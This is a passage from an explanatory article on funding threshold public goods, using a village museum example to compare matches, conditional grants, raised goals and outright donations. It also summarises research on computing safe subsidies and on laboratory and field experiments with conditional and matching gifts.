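| 0.375 to under 1.25 | 2 | 3 to under 10 | 11 to under 18, opens |
| 1.25 to under 1.75 | none | 0 | 0, stays shut |
| above 1.75 | 3 | more than 21 | more than 33, opens |

The second harmful range begins where one gift and its match are enough to open the museum. A second gift is then unnecessary, but the museum is still too small to make giving alone worthwhile.

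Harmful rates make up 43 percent of the range below 1.75, compared with 44 percent for fixed donations below the threshold. A foundation that chose a rate at random from that range would therefore be about as likely to do harm as one that chose a fixed sum at random from below the threshold. The foundation that chose a rate would at least keep its money if nobody gave.

The common one-to-one match is safe here, but the residents must still decide which two of them give. If they cannot agree and each gives with the same probability, a resident who gives loses at least 0.12 units on average, whatever that probability is.

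### A grant that depends on the gifts

Suppose the foundation promises its 2 units only if all three residents give. If they do, the museum holds 14 units and each resident gets 5.09. If one backs out, the other two collections come to 8 units, the foundation gives nothing, and the museum stays shut. The resident who backed out has only her own 4 units. No one gains by backing out, so everyone giving is an equilibrium again.

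It is also a little easier to reach than it was without the foundation. A resident gains by giving if

$$\tfrac{56}{11}\,p^2\ge4,$$

where *p* is the probability that each of the others gives. She needs *p* to be at least 0.886, compared with 0.957 before. That is still a lot of confidence, and even a conditional grant of 8 units would only reduce it to 0.742. The grant makes success more valuable but does nothing for a resident whose neighbours let her down.

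The foundation can pay its grant only if gifts alone reach the original threshold of 9 units. It doesn't need to know what anyone owns or how much they value the museum to do this. Any group that would have funded the project without help can still do so, however large the grant is. If one member withdraws, the gifts fall short and the group loses both the project and the grant.

This rule also prevents ordinary crowding out when people can give any amount. If the residents could give part of a collection, an unconditional donation of 2 units would let them reduce their gifts from 9 units to 7. With the condition, they have to give the full 9 to receive the donation, and the museum opens with 11.

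The rule does not help a group that cannot reach the threshold on its own, such as the three members who together own 9 units and need 11. An outsider could instead offer them 6 units if all three give, which costs the same as the match. A conditional grant never has to cost more than a match that works, because if one member withdraws, the group loses the whole grant rather than only the match on her gift.

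The condition works only if residents believe the foundation will enforce it. If two residents give and the third does not, the museum is 1 unit short, and a foundation that wants it to open will be tempted to pay anyway. Residents who expect this face the same incentives as they would with an unconditional donation. The foundation could make its refusal more believable by promising the 2 units to a different museum if this one misses its target.

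### Raising the goal, paying for everything or paying later

The foundation can also donate its 2 units unconditionally if the museum raises its minimum from 9 units to 11 at the same time. Two collections and the donation come to 10 units, which is below the new minimum. The residents' choices and payoffs are the same as with the conditional grant, so they need the same confidence of 0.886.

Again, people have to believe that the project won't go ahead if it misses the higher goal. A museum with 10 units could open under the old minimum, and its organisers may not want to keep it shut. A higher goal is more convincing if the extra money pays for something with a minimum size of its own, such as a larger building. If the goal is missed, the foundation's items will also sit in a closed museum unless the foundation can take them back. Raising the goal for the village well would be pointless,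 because a well built with 800 coins is no better than one built with 600.

If the foundation donates 9 units, the museum opens without any gifts from residents. Each resident keeps her collection and ends up with 7.27 units. The donation costs 4.5 times as much as the conditional grant and produces a smaller museum. But the museum opens whatever the residents believe about each other, which is a considerable advantage if they are unlikely to cooperate.

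| Foundation's offer | Best equilibrium | Museum's total | Foundation pays | Residents end up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | three give | 12 | 0 | 4.36 each |
| 2 units, unconditionally | nobody gives | 2, shut | 2 | 4 each |
| Match of 0.1 | three give | 13.2 | 1.2 | 4.80 each |
| Match of 1 | two give | 16 | 8 | 5.82 for givers, 9.82 for the other |
| 2 units if all three give | three give | 14 | 2 | 5.09 each |
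| 2 units, and a goal of 11 | three give | 14 | 2 | 5.09 each |
| 9 units | nobody gives | 9, opens | 9 | 7.27 each |

The foundation could also wait until the residents have given and then add the 2 units as a surprise. The donation cannot affect gifts that people have already made. But this works only while residents don't expect it, and they will come to expect it if the foundation does the same for every museum. What they expect matters more than when the money arrives. If they think the foundation enlarges only museums that have already reached their minimum, they treat the money as a conditional grant. If they think it rescues museums that fall short, they have less reason to give, as people did in Hall's experiment when the government promised to step in.

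### Why a safe amount is hard to work out

Checking every amount is easy with three identical residents. But thirty people with different endowments can form more than a billion groups of givers, and any of these might be the group whose total lies between every member's floor and ceiling.

Chen and colleagues prove that this question is NP-complete. They start from the partition problem, which is to decide whether half of the numbers in a list add up to exactly half of the list's total. They turn any list into a game where the floor and the lowest ceiling are only one unit apart, so a group can land between them only if the list can be split this way.

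It is just as hard to find a subsidy guaranteed to be within, say, ten times the smallest one that works. When the smallest is zero, ten times it is also zero, so a method with that guarantee would have to identify every game that needs no subsidy, which is the original problem.

Chen and colleagues offer a fast method with a different guarantee. It tries each member's floor as a possible total for the project. For each total, it keeps only the members willing to give at that total and adds them one by one, richest first, until the next gift would exceed the total. The subsidy fills the remaining gap. The method then picks the smallest subsidy it has found. This is never more than the smallest subsidy that works or the largest single endowment, whichever is larger.

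For the museum, every resident's floor is 11 units. The method adds two collections and stops because a third would bring the total to 12, so the recommended subsidy is 3 units. This is within the guarantee, since a collection is worth 4, but the residents could have opened the museum without any subsidy. A subsidy of 3 also leaves both givers exactly breaking even, so neither would give if they valued the museum 1 percent less than the foundation thought. A subsidy of 4 would be safer because it puts the total in the middle of the range instead of at its edge.

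The method does better in the example where ten owners have 2 units each and five have 5 each. It finds that six small owners can reach the threshold of 12 with no subsidy, and that two large owners would give if the subsidy were about 4.3 units. Chen and colleagues point out that a funder might prefer to spend more so that richer people contribute first.

In practice, the computation is probably not the main obstacle. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and the games in the proof use very large numbers. If a few hundred people have endowments between 1 and 100 whole units, a computer can work through all the totals they could reach without listing every group. A funder who helps several similar projects may also be able to learn from experience. Balcan, Pozzi and Sharma (2024), in *Subsidy Design for Better Social Outcomes*, study other games in which the best subsidy is hard to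 compute, and prove that a planner can learn good subsidies from a manageable number of similar games.

The information is harder to get. Chen and colleagues assume the funder knows everyone's endowment and reward level, but acknowledge that people may misreport them. Suppose one museum resident claims a reward level of 0.3 instead of her true 4/11. Her floor would then appear to be above her ceiling, so a funder using the method would leave her out and ask the other two to give. She would keep her collection, enjoy the museum and end up with 8 units, twice as much as either of the others.

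### Experiments with conditional money

A condition might discourage people because they can no longer count on the outside money. Le Coent, Thoyer and Préget (2014), in *Why pay for nothing?*, tested this with 140 people in Montpellier, mostly students, in groups of four. Each person had 20 tokens per round and could put any number of them into a common account. If the group put in at least 40, each member received 0.3 tokens for every token in the account, so a larger project was worth more, as in the museum example.

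The subsidy went to the givers and not into the project. In some groups, givers got back 0.3 tokens for each token they gave. In others, they got this only if the group reached 40. The next table covers the first ten rounds:

| Subsidy | Groups | Rounds that reached the threshold | Average group contribution | Benefit per token of subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 38% | 27.8 | – |
| Unconditional | 7 | 63% | 41.8 | 3.5 |
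| Conditional | 8 | 59% | 38.0 | 4.0 |

Making the subsidy conditional did not significantly reduce success, and it saved the money that went to failed rounds under the unconditional subsidy. But groups with the conditional subsidy had less protection from a bad start. Those that reached the threshold in the first round mostly kept reaching it, while contributions in the others soon fell towards zero.

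Other groups played ten rounds without a subsidy and then ten with one. Success rose from 42 to 86 percent with the conditional subsidy and from 33 to 69 percent with the unconditional one. No groups played all twenty rounds without a subsidy, so part of the increase may have come from practice or from starting afresh. The evidence from the first ten rounds is also weaker than the success rates suggest, because Le Coent and colleagues found no significant differences when they compared average contributions group by group.

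Limbach, Rozan and colleagues (2023), in *Can collective conditionality improve agri-environmental contracts?*, repeated the experiment with farmers and described it in terms of water quality. The farmers cooperated more successfully than the students had, and again the two subsidies led to similar contributions. The condition seems to have had two offsetting effects, one through the risk farmers perceived and the other through what they expected others to give. A real programme in Alsace, described in *Coordinating farms in collective agri-environmental schemes* (Limbach and Rozan, 2023), works in much the same way. It pays farmers to protect the habitat of the European hamster, but only once the share of conserved land in their zone reaches a threshold.

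These payments do not count towards the threshold, so they cannot make anyone's contribution unnecessary. The experiments suggest that a condition does little harm, but they do not test whether it prevents the museum's problem.

Gee and Schreck (2017), in *Do Beliefs about Peers Matter for Donation Matching?*, tested an offer closer to the foundation's conditional grant. They wrote to former participants in a non-profit educational programme and told some of them that they were in a group of ten, and that the charity would receive an extra $50 if at least three of the ten gave. Of those told this, 3.7 percent gave, compared with 1.6 percent of those offered no outside money and 2.3 percent of those offered a one-to-one match. The difference from the one-to-one match was not statistically significant. The threshold applied only to the outside money, and the charity's work would continue whether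 or not the group met it.

Gee and Schreck think people gave because they felt their gift might secure the $50. If so, most of them greatly overestimated the chance. When 3.7 percent of people give independently, the chance that exactly two of the other nine give, so that one more gift secures the money, is about 4 percent. A person was much more likely to be pivotal when a single gift was enough, yet that version had the lowest response of any with outside money. The laboratory evidence is clearer. In *Pivotal or Popular*, Gee, Kiyawat and colleagues fixed people's beliefs about whether their gift would trigger a match, and those whose gift was pivotal were more than twice as likely to give.

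The same figures show that a condition can raise gifts and still fail to deliver the grant. At a response rate of 3.7 percent, a group of ten would have three or more givers only about once in 200 times, so the charity would almost never receive the $50. A higher requirement can still work, though. *Contingent match incentives increase donations* (Anik, Norton and Ariely, 2014) found that a match that applied only if 75 percent of others gave was the most effective at getting people to commit to recurring donations.

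### Matches in the field

*Community Involvement in Public Goods Provision* (Walker 2011) tested matches and thresholds in four communities in southern Ghana. About 600 people could donate to a local project, such as a maternity ward or a school toilet, in five rounds in 2009. In each round, Walker gave them some cash and let them draw a match rate of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 from a bag. In the last two rounds, he also set a fundraising target for each community and promised to refund donations from those rounds if the community missed its target.

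The two highest match rates raised donations by about 10 pesewas, and the lower rates had no clear effect. The average donation was about 70 pesewas, so a match that added 2 pesewas for each one given brought in roughly 150 pesewas of outside money and 10 more from the donor. Such a match is useful for a funder who wants to enlarge the project, but it hardly changes what people give.

Donations rose by another 22 to 33 pesewas in the two rounds with a target, and all four communities reached theirs. However, Walker introduced the target for everyone at once, in the same rounds in which he gave people more cash. He adjusted for the extra cash, but the estimate is still less reliable than the one for the randomly drawn match rates. The match counted towards the target, as it does in the museum example. But people could give any amount, and with so many potential donors in each community, few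 could have thought the project depended on their own donation.

Matches may also work because of who offers them, as Karlan and List (2014) suggest in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations to Fund Public Goods?* They wrote to 61,483 people who had never given to TechnoServe, a charity that helps small businesses and farms in poor countries. All the letters offered a two-to-one match, but only half named the Gates Foundation as its source. Letters that named the foundation raised 51 percent more on average than those that didn't. In a second experiment, with existing donors, the Gates match raised 81 percent more than no match.

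People who learned that the match came from the Gates Foundation also gave more after the match ended. Karlan and List conclude that donors took the foundation's support as a sign that TechnoServe was a good charity. The project had no threshold, so the experiment did not test the effect on pivotal gifts. The results suggest that a well-known funder should attach its name to the offer. In an earlier experiment, the same economists found that a match raised donations to a political charity, but a higher match rate did not raise them further.

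In a field experiment reported in *Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity*, Rondeau and List found an increase in giving when the charity announced a lead donor's gift, but not when it offered to match donations.

A funder can also refund part of each gift. In theory, a 50 percent refund is equivalent to a one-to-one match, because either way it costs a donor 50 cents to get a dollar to the charity. *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Dey and colleagues, 2025) combines 137 estimates from 26 experimental papers and finds that people respond much more strongly to matches. It measures the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in what the charity receives divided by the percentage change in the cost of giving. In the July 2026 revision, the average is −2.44 for matches and −0.73 for refunds.

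The elasticity for matches is based on the total the charity receives, including the matching money. A one-to-one match that left gifts unchanged would double that total and halve the cost of giving, so its elasticity would be −2. The average of −2.44 therefore suggests only a modest increase in people's own gifts. For a 50 percent refund, an elasticity of −0.73 means the charity receives about 36 percent more. But donors get half of that total back, so they spend less of their own money than before.

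Clochard and colleagues find a smaller difference between matches and refunds in field experiments than in laboratory experiments. They also find signs that journals favoured studies with large effects, and the overall response is weaker after they correct for this. They excluded matches that depend on a threshold, because giving then has no single cost. Their averages therefore cover the matches that charities usually offer, but not those that could help a project reach its minimum without some of its donors.
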